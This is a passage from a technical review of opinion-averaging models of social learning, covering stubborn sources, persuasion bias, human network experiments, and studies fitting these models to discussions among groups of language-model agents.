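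Links among readers therefore limit how far apart sources can drive them, but they offer little protection against a shared error. If every reader reads every source group, the right weights can bring all the readers to any common mixture of the sources' answers, as long as each answer has some share. The readers' own evidence plays no part in this calculation because the formula keeps the earlier condition that this evidence can't tell the answers apart.

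### When the reader's evidence can tell the difference

In a second version of the three-agent example, the signals of the reader, agent 3, do distinguish between the hypotheses. Its test comes up "heads" with probability 0.4 if the first source's answer is right, 0.3 if the second source's answer is right, and 0.8 under the hypothesis that is true for agent 3. On its own, agent 3 would become certain of the truth, but with the same weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its belief never settles.

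Salami and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the belief did settle, with probabilities b, c and d for the three hypotheses. These would have to stay the same after heads and after tails. If d isn't zero, the overall chance of heads must be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the chance of tails 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. These add up to 0.7 instead of 1, so d must be zero. The equations for b then require the chance of heads to be 0.4 and b to be 1/3. But when d is zero, the chance of heads is 0.4 only if b is 1, which contradicts b being 1/3.

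Agent 3's beliefs never settle, but its belief in the truth narrowly survives, so it doesn't only swing between the two sources' answers. When that belief is small, heads multiplies it by about 1.6 and tails cuts it to about a fifth. Heads comes up eight times in ten, so the belief roughly doubles over ten typical rounds. A long run of heads raises it to 48%, and a single tail then cuts it to 15%. The sources don't fully control agent 3, but they prevent it from learning what it could have found out alone.

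The same reasoning gives a threshold when one source is certain of a false answer. Each round of averaging multiplies the reader's belief in the truth by 1 − w, where w is the weight the reader gives the source. The belief keeps recovering only if the divergence of the reader's signals exceeds −ln(1 − w). The table applies this threshold to C and the lead, for queries with different probabilities of giving the right indication. The percentages show the level that C's belief in the database approaches during an unbroken run of failed queries.

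| Accuracy of C's query | Weight of 0.1 on the lead | Weight of 0.4 on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| **70%** | 83% | falls to 0 |
| **80%** | 87% | 47% |
| **90%** | 89% | 55% |

If C worked alone, any of these queries would eventually make it certain. With a weight of 0.4 on the lead and a 60% query, C's belief in the database shrinks even in rounds when the query fails, because the evidence multiplies it by at most 1.5 and the averaging by 0.6. So a source can gain total control even when the theorem's condition doesn't hold. With the 80% query, C's belief in the truth never disappears, but C doesn't come to think the truth more likely than not. This is override in the full sense, because C has good and growing evidence for an answer that it doesn't adopt.

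If readers react weakly to new evidence, the sources again control what they believe. Salami and colleagues add a factor γ, so that an agent's belief after a signal is γ times the Bayesian update plus 1 − γ times its old belief. They call this "self-awareness", by analogy with a person who isn't easily swayed by a single observation. They prove that each reader's long-run belief then differs from the mixture the sources would impose by at most a fixed multiple of γ. For agent 3, which gives sources a weight of 0.3, the multiple is 1/0.3. With γ at 0.01, its long-run probabilities stay within 0.033 of 1/3, 2/3 and 0, even though it could have learned the truth from its signals.

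The guarantee is weak for larger values of γ. In a second run of the eight-agent simulation, the readers had informative signals and γ was 0.1. The formula allows agent 7's belief to differ from its predicted 64.5% by as much as 46 percentage points, which rules out very little. The simulated beliefs still stayed close to the predicted values.

### Does averaging logarithms change the answer?

Instead of averaging their probabilities directly, agents can average the logarithms of those probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is called logarithmic, or geometric, averaging. With two hypotheses, it is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. An equal-weight average of 50% and 1% is 25.5% under arithmetic averaging and about 9% under logarithmic averaging, so a confident opinion counts for more under the logarithmic method.

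Kayaalp and colleagues prove that strongly connected groups learn the truth exponentially fast under both rules, and that logarithmic averaging is never slower. In well-connected groups, it is strictly faster unless all agents receive the same data. Its speed is the average of the agents' divergences, weighted by their influence in the DeGroot model, so a poorly informed agent does little harm if it has little influence.

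However, an agent that listens mostly to itself can have a lot of influence even when the others give it little weight. If it gives itself a weight of 0.99 and every other agent gives it 0.01, it still has half the influence. If the others lower that weight to 0.001, its share falls to 9%.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) also finds that arithmetic averaging is slower. The agents in its simulations know only roughly how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, and with arithmetic averaging the group's final belief depends on the order in which the signals arrive.

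On one-way graphs, logarithmic averaging can leave readers worse off. Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, prove that each reader becomes certain of a single hypothesis, and that only the sources' evidence and how much each source influences that reader determine which one. This holds even when the reader's own signals can separate the hypotheses, so the reader's evidence has no effect on the final answer, however good it is.

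The reader's own evidence fades while the sources' confidence keeps growing. Suppose C gives the lead a weight of 0.4, and its query adds an average of 0.83 per round to its log-odds for the database. C keeps only 60% of its accumulated log-odds each time it averages them with the lead's, so its own evidence never contributes more than about 1.25 on average. If the lead's evidence adds 0.1 per round in favour of the network, the lead's log-odds grow without limit. After about 14 rounds, C typically favours the network as well, although its evidence is eight times as strong as the lead's.

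A reader can also become certain of a hypothesis that neither group of sources believes. Matta and colleagues give an example with three hypotheses, under which the average signal is −Δ, 0 or +Δ. One source group receives signals averaging −Δ and the other receives signals averaging +Δ. The reader adopts a group's answer only if that group has more than 75% of the influence on the reader. Otherwise, the reader becomes certain of the middle value.

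In one of their simulations, the first group was three times as large as the second. Three of the four readers adopted the first group's answer, but the fourth, which got 64.5% of its influence from that group, settled on the middle answer. Under arithmetic averaging, with signals that can't separate the hypotheses, the fourth reader would have put 64.5% of its belief on the first group's answer, 35.5% on the second's and none on the middle one. When the two groups were the same size and had similar numbers of readers, all the readers moved towards the middle answer.

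The theorem assumes that the sources' evidence, taken together, favours one hypothesis. It therefore doesn't cover a lead that states an opinion once and learns nothing more. In that case, the result depends on how strongly the lead states its opinion. If the lead stays at 90% for the network, C's belief in the database hovers around 28% under logarithmic averaging. If the lead stays at 70%, C's belief hovers around 60%, so C favours the right answer. But if the lead gives the database a probability of zero, C's belief in it drops to zero at once and stays there, which Kayaalp and colleagues call a veto. Arithmetic averaging has no veto, so it is safer against a source that claims certainty.

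Agents may also use different rules from one another, or change them over time. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that strongly connected groups can still learn the truth in that case, provided the rules meet certain conditions and nobody changes whom they read. The quality of the agents' evidence limits how fast they can learn, whatever rules they use, and one uninformed agent can make the whole group learn more slowly than exponentially. The proof doesn't apply to readers of a source that reads nobody, because a group containing such a source isn't strongly connected.

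### When the discussion is short

All these results describe what happens after very many rounds. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) studies earlier rounds, in large random networks where ordinary agents receive true signals every round and stubborn agents promote a falsehood. Each agent keeps running counts of the evidence for and against, and averages them with its neighbours' counts. The stubborn agents' counts grow as if every round had brought them more proof.

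More rounds bring more true signals, but they also give the falsehood time to spread. Vial and Subramanian find that ordinary agents learn the truth first and then "forget" it. The outcome depends on the number of rounds multiplied by, roughly, the share of reading links that lead to stubborn agents. A typical agent ends near the truth when this product is close to zero and adopts the falsehood when it is very large. With one link in a thousand leading to a stubborn agent, the shift from truth to falsehood would take on the order of a thousand rounds.

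Stopping early can therefore protect a large group with few stubborn agents. It protects a small team with a lead less well, because a third of each worker's links may go to the same source. The theorem concerns networks that grow without limit, but its logic suggests that such a team must stop within a few rounds. Vial and Subramanian also find that an attacker does best by attaching stubborn agents to targets that have many readers but read few others.

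### New evidence and old evidence for an AI agent

The guarantee about strongly connected groups holds only if agents keep receiving evidence. In *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018) give an example in which each agent receives one signal at the start and afterwards sees only others' best guesses. Five members of a "royal family" read one another, and everybody else, the commoners, reads all five. One of the five also reads one commoner, which makes the group strongly connected.

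If all five start out wrong and the private signals are weak, everyone adopts their error, even though the agents reason by Bayes' rule. When each signal is right 60% of the time, the five all start out wrong about 1% of the time, and adding commoners doesn't lower that figure.

One-off evidence can also be lost when agents answer in turn. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the basic model, in which each agent sees its predecessors' choices but not their signals. Once the first two agents make the same choice, the third does best to copy them whatever its own signal, and so does every agent after it. If signals are right 60% of the time, the sequence ends on the wrong answer about 37% of the time, however long it is. If the agents could also see one another's signals, they would eventually settle on the right answer.

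For an AI agent, new evidence in this sense means an observation that could have come out differently from the earlier ones. Examples include repeated measurements of a live system, tests on fresh inputs, and experiments whose results vary by chance. A tool call doesn't necessarily provide new evidence, because running the same deterministic test on the same code returns the same result, and a repeated web search may return the same pages. An agent that reads a long file in pieces receives new evidence until it reaches the end.

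A fixed document should count as evidence only once, even if it stays in the agent's context for the whole discussion. If C started at even odds, its log entry, which is nine times as common in database failures, justifies odds of 9 to 1. Counting the entry as new evidence in each of three rounds would produce odds of 729 to 1. The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes C's situation better if C has only the log. The two-step rule applies if C can also query the database while the others are talking.

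## When does concentrated influence make a group less accurate?

Concentrated influence makes a group less accurate when an agent's share of the group's opinion is too far from the share its evidence warrants. Suppose nine readers replace their own opinions with that of a source that reads no other agent. If the source's evidence is a quarter as good as one reader's, the group's error variance is 37 times the lowest it could have been. If the source's evidence is twenty times as good as one reader's, the group is more accurate than it would be if all ten agents' opinions had equal weight.

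### The best weights

Suppose several agents estimate the same number, such as the minute at which the website's database stopped. Each agent's first opinion is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and are independent of one another, and agent i's error has variance v_i. If agent i's first opinion has a weight of q_i in the group's opinion, and the weights add up to 1, the group's error variance is

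q_1² v_1 + q_2² v_2 + ...

Liu and colleagues use the same formula for groups of language models. The formula squares each agent's weight, so doubling the weight quadruples what that agent's error adds to the total.

Moving a little weight from agent 1 to agent 2 lowers the first term at a rate of 2q_1v_1 and raises the second at a rate of 2q_2v_2. If these rates differ, moving weight one way or the other would reduce the total. At the best weights, then, q_i v_i is the same for every agent, which makes each weight proportional to 1/v_i, the agent's evidence quality. An agent with twice the evidence quality should have twice the influence. With these weights, the group's error variance is

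1 / (1/v_1 + 1/v_2 + ...)

The qualities add up, so we can measure one agent's evidence in units of another's. If a reader's error variance is 1, a source with variance 4 counts as a quarter of a reader, and a source with variance 0.05 counts as 20 readers.

### One source and nine readers

In the earlier example, the source's share of the readers' average opinion rises to 100% if the readers only average, and to 29% if each also bases a fifth of every update on its own first opinion. The table gives the error variance of the readers' average for three sources, assuming each reader's first opinion has an error variance of 1.

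| Source's error variance | Source's best share | Best weights | Equal weights for all ten | 29% share (anchored) | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 2.7% | 0.108 | 0.13 | 0.383 | 4 |
| **1** | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.138 | 1 |
| **0.05** | 69% | 0.0345 | 0.0905 | 0.061 | 0.05 |

The source in the first row is so poor that the readers would do better to ignore it, which gives a variance of 0.111, than to give it equal weight. For the excellent source in the last row, equal weights are the worst of the options in the table.

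If the source has a share p and its best share is p*, the error variance exceeds its minimum by

(p − p*)² (v + 1/9)

where v is the source's error variance and the nine readers split the rest evenly. Too little influence therefore costs as much as too much by the same margin. Equal weights give the excellent source 59 percentage points less than it deserves, while a takeover gives it only 31 points more.

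A complete takeover beats equal weights only if the source is worth more than 11 readers. In general, the threshold for a group with n readers is n + 2. Anchored readers, who give the source 29% of the weight, do better than equal weights with any source worth more than about 2.2 readers, and 29% is the best share for a source worth 3.6. Anchoring is also safer than a takeover when nobody knows how good the source is. It cuts the error variance from 4 to 0.383 if the source is poor and raises it only from 0.05 to 0.061 if the source is excellent.

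Without anchoring, the best time to stop the discussion depends on how good the source is. With the poor source, every round raises the error variance, from 0.111 before the discussion to 0.13 after one round, 0.35 after three and 1.7 after ten. With the excellent source, the readers are most accurate after 11 rounds, when its share is close to 69% and their error variance is 0.0345. After that, the variance rises back towards 0.05.

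All these figures assume independent errors, but agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two readers have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the nine has a variance of 0.56 instead of 0.11, which makes it less accurate than the average of two independent readers. If the poor source's errors are unrelated to theirs, it is then more useful to the group and should get 12% of the influence instead of 2.7%.

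### Effective sample size

A common measure of how widely a group spreads its influence is the effective sample size:

N_eff = 1 / (q_1² + q_2² + ...)

If all the agents have equally good evidence, the group is as accurate as a simple average of N_eff independent opinions. N_eff is 10 when ten agents have equal weight and 1 when one agent has all the influence. When the source has 29% of the weight in the readers' average and the readers' first opinions split the rest, N_eff is 7.2, so concentration reduces accuracy as much as losing about three opinions would.

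Effective sample size does not account for evidence quality. With the excellent source, the best weights have an effective sample size of 2.1, while equal weights have 10 and produce 2.6 times the error variance. A low effective sample size is a warning sign only when there is no reason to think the influential agents have better evidence.

### Does a larger group become more accurate?

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied groups of DeGroot averagers in which each member starts with the true value plus an independent error of limited size. They proved that the group's final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential member's share of influence goes to zero.

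The proof follows from the variance formula. If the largest share is s, each squared share is at most s times the share itself. The shares add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most s, and the group's error variance must shrink toward zero as s does. Conversely, the most influential member's error contributes s² times its variance, which the other members' independent errors cannot cancel on average. If one member keeps a tenth of the influence, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, even in a group of a million.

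Anchoring doesn't make a large group accurate if every reader keeps giving a non-reading source a weight of 0.1, because the source's share then stays at 29% however many readers there are. With the poor source, going from nine readers to a million lowers the error variance only from 0.383 to 0.327.

The theorem assumes that everyone's error variance stays above some fixed minimum. Without this assumption, a group could become accurate by following a leader whose evidence kept improving. Golub and Jackson therefore exempt leaders whose information outweighs everyone else's from their warning about attention to small groups. The theorem also concerns groups that grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a team of ten is wrong to follow an excellent source.

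One of their examples shows how much a leader needs to read. If each follower gives the leader a weight of a, and the leader gives the followers a total weight of b, the leader's influence is

a / (a + b)

When a is 0.1, as in the nine-reader group, a leader that never reads has all the influence, and one that takes a tenth of each update from its readers has half. The excellent source would have its best share, 69%, if it took 4.5% of each update from the readers, so even an agent with far better evidence than the others should read a little. The poor source would still have 9% of the influence if it gave all its weight to others. To lower that to its best share, 2.7%, the readers would also have to give it less weight.

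A source can dominate a group even if few agents read it directly. Golub and Jackson describe a line of agents in which each one weights the agent before it heavily and the agent after it lightly. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the first agent gives 0.9 to itself, the first agent has about 89% of the influence however long the line is, even though only the second agent reads it directly.

Golub and Jackson also give two conditions that together guarantee accuracy in a growing group. No small set of agents may receive vastly more weight than it gives out, and any small set above a certain size must give some minimum weight to the bulk of the group. The line meets the first condition but not the second, because agents near its start give almost no weight to the rest.

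How quickly a group agrees doesn't indicate how accurate it is. If everyone copies one agent, they agree after a single round and share that agent's error. A large group takes much longer to agree but ends up close to the truth when each agent keeps nearly all the weight on its own opinion and spreads the rest evenly among the others.

### Royal families

In 1998, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the "royal family" that Mossel and colleagues used in their example of rational agents going wrong. People in Bala and Goyal's model repeatedly choose between actions, and see what their neighbours chose and how well it turned out. If everybody watches the same few people, and those few are mistaken about which action is best, the whole society can settle on the worse one.

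Stubbornness can be useful in that model. According to Golub and Jackson, Bala and Goyal's condition for success is roughly that each action has a very confident supporter whose results can reach everyone through a chain of observers. The supporter of the best action keeps trying it, its neighbours see that it works well, and the practice spreads. In the website example, if the lead insists on restarting the network equipment and everyone sees the site stay down, the failed restarts are evidence against its theory. A lead that only repeats its summary produces no evidence, as in the DeGroot model.

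When agents can only talk, the group's accuracy depends largely on whether they reason or average. Mossel and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, rational agents with one private signal each almost certainly all reach the right answer, provided that agents always read those who read them and that signals vary continuously in strength, so that exact ties don't occur. The result holds for every connected network, including a star. If the agents in a star instead average, giving equal weight to themselves and everyone they read, the hub keeps more than a third of the influence at any group size. By Golub and Jackson's theorem, the group then never becomes reliably accurate.

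### Counting the same evidence twice

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) introduced the term "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* to describe how agents that average opinions count repeated information as new. This bias makes an agent's influence depend on its connections as well as its accuracy.

The first round of averaging can be rational. If ten agents have equally good evidence and each reader gives all ten first opinions a weight of 0.1, the readers have the best possible estimate after one round, with an error variance of 0.1. Their mistake is to apply the same weights again, because later rounds add no new evidence. Their error variance rises to 0.13 after three rounds in total and 0.44 after ten. In the limit it is 1, the same as a single agent's.

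A fully rational reader in this group would stop updating after the first round, because later messages contain nothing that it hasn't already counted. In a sparser network, it would have to work out how much of each message is new. Suppose the lead, B and C are estimating when the website failed, with equally good evidence. The lead says 10:00. B privately thinks 10:06, averages that with the lead's estimate and reports 10:03. C thinks 10:09 and reads both reports. If C averages its own estimate with the two reports, it gets 10:04, and the lead's estimate has a weight of one half. If C knows that B averaged its own estimate with the lead's, it can recover B's original 10:06. The average is then 10:05, with each agent's estimate counting for a third.

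This correction requires C to know whom B has read and how B combined the answers, and it gets harder as the network grows. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) cites a result from DeMarzo and colleagues that N fully rational agents need at most N² rounds to pool their information. That limit is 16 rounds for four agents and 100 for ten.

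Repeated counting also gives disproportionate influence to the first agent to answer. Suppose agents answer in turn, and each takes a plain average of its own evidence and all the earlier answers. The first agent's opinion makes up half of the second answer. The third agent counts that opinion twice, once directly and once through the second answer, so it makes up half of the third answer too, and of every later one. In a long chain, the second agent's evidence has a sixth of the influence on the final answer and the third's has a twelfth. The final answer's effective sample size never rises above about 3.4, however many agents join.

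In some networks the repetitions cancel out. DeMarzo and colleagues showed that equally well-informed agents that average estimates reach the best estimate if the weights each agent receives, including the weight it gives itself, add up to 1. In the nine-reader group, the source receives 1.9 and each reader 0.9. Golub and Jackson point out that exact balance is very demanding, and that a large group can come close to the truth without it.

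### Do people average or reason?

Brandts and colleagues tested for persuasion bias in 144 students in Barcelona, who worked in groups of four. Each student received a private signal, a noisy reading of an unknown target number. The students then sent their estimates along fixed links for 16 rounds and could see a diagram of the network throughout. More accurate estimates earned more money. Each group repeated the task up to four times with new targets.

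In a balanced network, where agents formed a ring and each read both neighbours, the four signals had weights of 19% to 29% in the later estimates, and the differences could have been due to chance. In an unbalanced network, agent 1 read only agent 4, while all the others read agent 1. The weights in this network were close to the averaging model's predictions. A rational group would have weighted the signals equally, but equal weights fitted the data poorly.

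*Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) had found that people in another unbalanced network gave more weight than the averaging model predicts to members who read many others. Brandts and colleagues then tested the same network with 76 students in Valencia and again found weights closer to the model's.

| Share of the group's opinion | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
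|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First network, predicted** | 38% | 7% | 19% | 36% |
| **First network, measured in Barcelona** | 36% | 7% | 22% | 34% |
| **Second network, predicted** | 42% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| **Second network, measured in 2012** | 27% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| **Second network, measured in Valencia** | 46% | 3% | 21% | 29% |

In the first network, agents 3 and 4 each have two readers besides themselves, but agent 4 has nearly twice the predicted influence because one of its readers is agent 1. The measured shares also show this gap, which counting readers alone would not predict.

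The two results for the second network still conflict. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that people weight others by how many opinions those others hear, which is a sensible shortcut because someone who reads widely has more information to pass on. This rule would slow the influence of a source that reads nobody, but would not stop it. If the nine readers followed the rule strictly, each would give the source a weight of 1/91 instead of 1/10, and the source would need 63 rounds instead of seven to supply half of their opinion.

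These biases made the groups somewhat less accurate. With equally good signals, the measured weights correspond to effective sample sizes of 3.3 in Barcelona, 2.9 in Valencia and 3.9 in the 2012 experiment, compared with 4 for a rational group. Every agent in these networks read at least one other, so none of the experiments tested a source that reads no one. The groups also didn't fully agree by the end. In Barcelona, no group finished with four identical estimates.

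Whether people average others' opinions seems to depend on who they are. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) gave people a private clue about which of two possibilities was true and let them guess repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. An estimated 10% of 665 villagers in India reasoned by Bayes' rule, compared with 50% of 350 university students in Mexico. The rest behaved like DeGroot averagers, who follow the majority.

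### Are centralised groups of people less accurate?

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) measured accuracy directly in much larger groups. The researchers recruited people online and placed them at random in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks everyone had four neighbours, and in the centralised ones a single hub was linked to the other 39. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photo wearing hats. They answered once alone, then saw their neighbours' average answer and revised twice. Thirteen groups of each kind took part, along with eight control groups whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

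Each group's error is the distance between its average answer and the truth, in units of the standard deviation of people's independent answers. In the decentralised networks, this error fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

In the centralised networks, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the hub's first answer lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it lay on the other side. The hub was on the helpful side in 30 of 57 estimates, about as often as expected by chance. A hub could help without being accurate, because an answer that overshot the truth still pulled the average in the right direction.

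Shifts of this size are plausible under the averaging model. Most participants moved part of the way towards the answer they saw, giving their own answer an average weight of 63% in the first revision and 74% in the second. At those weights, the hub's first answer would have about 44% of the weight in the group's final average, and the effective sample size would fall from 40 to about five.

Such a large drop did not ruin the estimates, because most of the error in these groups came from people tending to be wrong in the same direction, which extra opinions don't correct. The average of the 40 participants missed by about 0.7 standard deviations. If their errors had been independent and centred on zero, it would typically have missed by about 0.13. A randomly chosen hub shares the group's bias, so giving it more influence adds some noise to an average that was already far from the true value.

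The decentralised groups improved because people with larger errors revised their answers more, even when Becker and colleagues controlled for how far those answers were from their neighbours'. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, but it meant that people with better answers revised less and so gained influence. Other experiments have found that exchanging estimates leads to herding instead. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the outcome depends on how the first estimates are spread out.

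Choosing a better hub would have been difficult in this experiment. People's errors on one kind of question barely correlated with their errors on another (0.03 to 0.04), so past accuracy gave almost no indication of who should be the hub.

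## Do language models revise their opinions as the averaging models assume?

Language models revise their opinions only partly as the averaging models assume. They usually move towards the opinions they read, and in one large experiment groups of them reached agreement at about the speed that averaging predicts. But the opinion they agreed on depended more on the topic than on a weighted average of their first opinions. Equations fitted to a finished discussion can match it closely, but a forecast from weights assigned beforehand did no better than guessing.

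### Fitting the equations to a finished discussion

The best fit comes from Abedini and colleagues. Their groups of four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then gave a probability for each of five options in each of ten rounds. The researchers told one agent in each group to defend a wrong answer. They then fitted the anchoring and weights in the Friedkin-Johnsen equations to the recorded probabilities. The agents never saw these equations.

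They measured the match with R², which is 1 if the equations reproduce every recorded probability and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the overall average. Across six models and both sets of questions, R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982, with the worst fit for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B. They also fitted the equations to the rounds through the seventh and used them to predict the last three. R² then ranged from 0.766 to 0.968, and the typical error ranged from about 5 to 18 percentage points.

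R² can be high because beliefs change slowly. Suppose recorded probabilities typically lie 30 points from their average and change by 5 points from one round to the next. A forecast of no change in the next round then has an R² of 0.97. Abedini and colleagues note that opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so the same forecast might also do well in rounds 8 to 10. Their fit results don't include that forecast for comparison.

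The instructions also encouraged something close to averaging. The prompt told the most agreeable agents to shift by 70–80% towards a peer that gave any reasons. Moderately agreeable agents were to shift by 30–40% if a peer exposed a real gap in their reasoning, and the least agreeable by 5% at most. The equations also have agents move a fixed fraction of the way towards a peer, so the good fit is weaker evidence of how these models would behave without such instructions.

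In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents only to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. Groups of five discussed for 20 rounds what kind of person "Noah" is. Noah is fictional, so the models were unlikely to have a view of him from training. A separate program scored how positive each message was, and the researchers fitted the weights afterwards.

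Groups running on DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost exactly, with a total error of 0.009, compared with 1.10 for Mistral Large. When the prompts also repeated each agent's first opinion, the fitted openness averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on the language model, so the agents were only weakly anchored to their first opinions.

These fits are easier to achieve than they look. The weights for five agents have 20 free parameters, and 20 rounds provide only 95 individual updates for fitting them. If the group agrees early, most of those updates carry little information. He and colleagues did not test the fitted weights on a second discussion.

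One group of five different models held discussions under both kinds of prompt, with the same starting stances. DeepSeek V3 gives 76% of its weight to Qwen2.5 in the first fit and none in the second. GPT-4o mini's weight on Llama 3.3 rises from 1% to 42%. Repeating the first opinions may have changed how much each model influenced the others, but shifts this large could also arise because many sets of weights fit one discussion about equally well.

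### Why fitted weights may fail in the next discussion

Suppose three agents start out 20%, 50% and 90% confident that the network caused an outage. All three run on the same model, which tends to put the chance at 80%, and after discussion they all say 80%. Someone fitting averaging weights afterwards can reproduce this result by giving the third agent three-quarters of the influence and the second agent one-quarter.

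In the next discussion, the first and third agents swap starting opinions, and the group again ends at 80%. The old weights predict 27.5%. Refitting the weights would give the first agent three-quarters of the influence, although no agent influenced another.

If the weights are chosen after the discussion, an averaging model can fit any result between the lowest and highest first opinions. Setting the weights beforehand, from the graph or the prompt, limits the model to a single prediction. A model can therefore fit a group's result well afterwards even if it failed to predict that result.

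Predicting later rounds of the same discussion is a weak check, since the three agents would already be close to 80% by then. A better check is to predict a discussion that was not used in the fitting.

### A forecast from assigned weights

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, fixed the weights in advance. They connected 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a network and told each one to give either 60% or 80% of the weight to its own previous opinion and to divide the rest equally among the agents it read. The agents then discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started out for, neutral or against. Another language model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

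The DeGroot forecast, which averages the agents' first opinions weighted by each agent's influence, had a root-mean-square error of 0.32, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When they used only for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

The forecasts can't have varied much, because the researchers drew the starting stances at random with equal chances, and a weighted average of 20 such stances usually falls within about 0.1 of the middle. The test therefore mainly shows that groups with balanced starting opinions don't stay balanced.

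Another 150 discussions started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. In discussions of veganism, the final opinions leaned in favour.

The averaging model did much better at predicting how quickly the agents came to agree. In a connected group whose members give some weight to themselves, the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is 1. The second-largest in absolute value, λ₂, is the factor by which disagreement eventually shrinks each round, so disagreement halves in

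ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. In French's three-agent example, λ₂ is 1/2, and disagreement eventually halves every round. If 20 agents all read one another and each gives itself a weight of 0.6, λ₂ is 0.58 and disagreement halves in 1.3 rounds. If each gives itself 0.8, it takes 2.9 rounds. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times in about 110 discussions with different graphs and self-weights, and the averages closely followed the formula.

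It may seem odd that the same weights predict the speed of agreement but not its result. This is what would happen if every agent also drifted towards an opinion b that its model already favours:

x(t+1) = (1 − β) W x(t) + β b

The drift is the same for every agent, so it cancels when one agent's opinion is subtracted from another's. Disagreement therefore still shrinks at a rate set by (1 − β)λ₂, while the group as a whole moves towards b.

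Even a small drift toward the model's own leaning eventually outweighs the first opinions. If β is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0.8, disagreement halves in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. The first opinions still have 60% of the influence on the group's opinion after ten rounds, but less than 2% after 80. The model's own leaning accounts for the rest.

Stating the weights as numbers also made the agents behave more like averagers. In 108 discussions without numerical self-weights, the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions was 0.165, about twice the 0.083 found with them.

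### The model's prior acts as a source

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested for such a drift. Thirty agents wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, each after reading up to ten posts by agents it followed. The agents ran on one of three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). For each model and topic, the researchers fitted eight different equations to 24 discussions, then compared the equations' predictions on eight new discussions.

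Adding a fixed opinion shared by all the agents, which the researchers call a bias term, to the averaging model reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Anchoring agents to their first opinions barely helped, as did giving more weight to neighbours with similar views. The weak effect of anchoring is surprising because the prompt reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post.

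In the fullest equation, an agent's next opinion has four main ingredients:

| Ingredient | Weight across the nine combinations of model and topic |
|---|---|
| **The agent's current opinion** | 60–70% |
| **The shared fixed opinion** | 17–37% |
| **Its neighbours' current opinions** | 0.4–17% |
| **Its own first opinion** | 0–4% |

In the averaging models, the fixed opinion corresponds to a non-reading source that every agent reads. As with the source and its nine anchored readers, the fixed opinion's long-run share of each agent's opinion depends only on its weight and the anchoring, not on the graph. With the fitted values, that share is between 88% and 100%. These groups therefore behave much as the theory of non-reading sources predicts, except that the source is something all the agents share rather than one of the agents.

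An actual source would share influence over the readers with the model's prior. Suppose each of the nine readers from the earlier example gives a weight of 0.1 to the source, 0.3 to the model's prior and 0.6 to the readers' current opinions. Their opinions then settle at a weighted average, with one-quarter of the weight on the source and three-quarters on the prior. The readers' first opinions have no influence on this result, whereas they would keep some under anchoring.

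Probine and colleagues warn that the bias term may reflect the prompt or the way they measured opinions, as well as the prior. They scored each post by how closely it resembled a text supporting the statement under discussion and a text opposing it. Until an agent had posted, they scored its instructions instead. If models write posts that sound more favourable than the agents' instructions, every agent's score will shift in the same direction, even if no agent changes its position.

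They also fitted a separate weight for every reading link. This always reduces the error on the discussions used for fitting, here by about 3%. On new discussions, the error in the average opinion fell from 0.207 to 0.192 in one set-up but rose from 0.249 to 0.310 in the other. Treating all of an agent's neighbours as equally influential worked about as well.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, model each agent as having a fixed opinion, or "hidden anchor", which they estimate from its answers. In every round, the agent moves part of the way towards the neighbour it reads and part of the way towards its anchor. This reduces to the DeGroot model if the anchor has no pull, and to the Friedkin-Johnsen model if the anchor equals the agent's first opinion.

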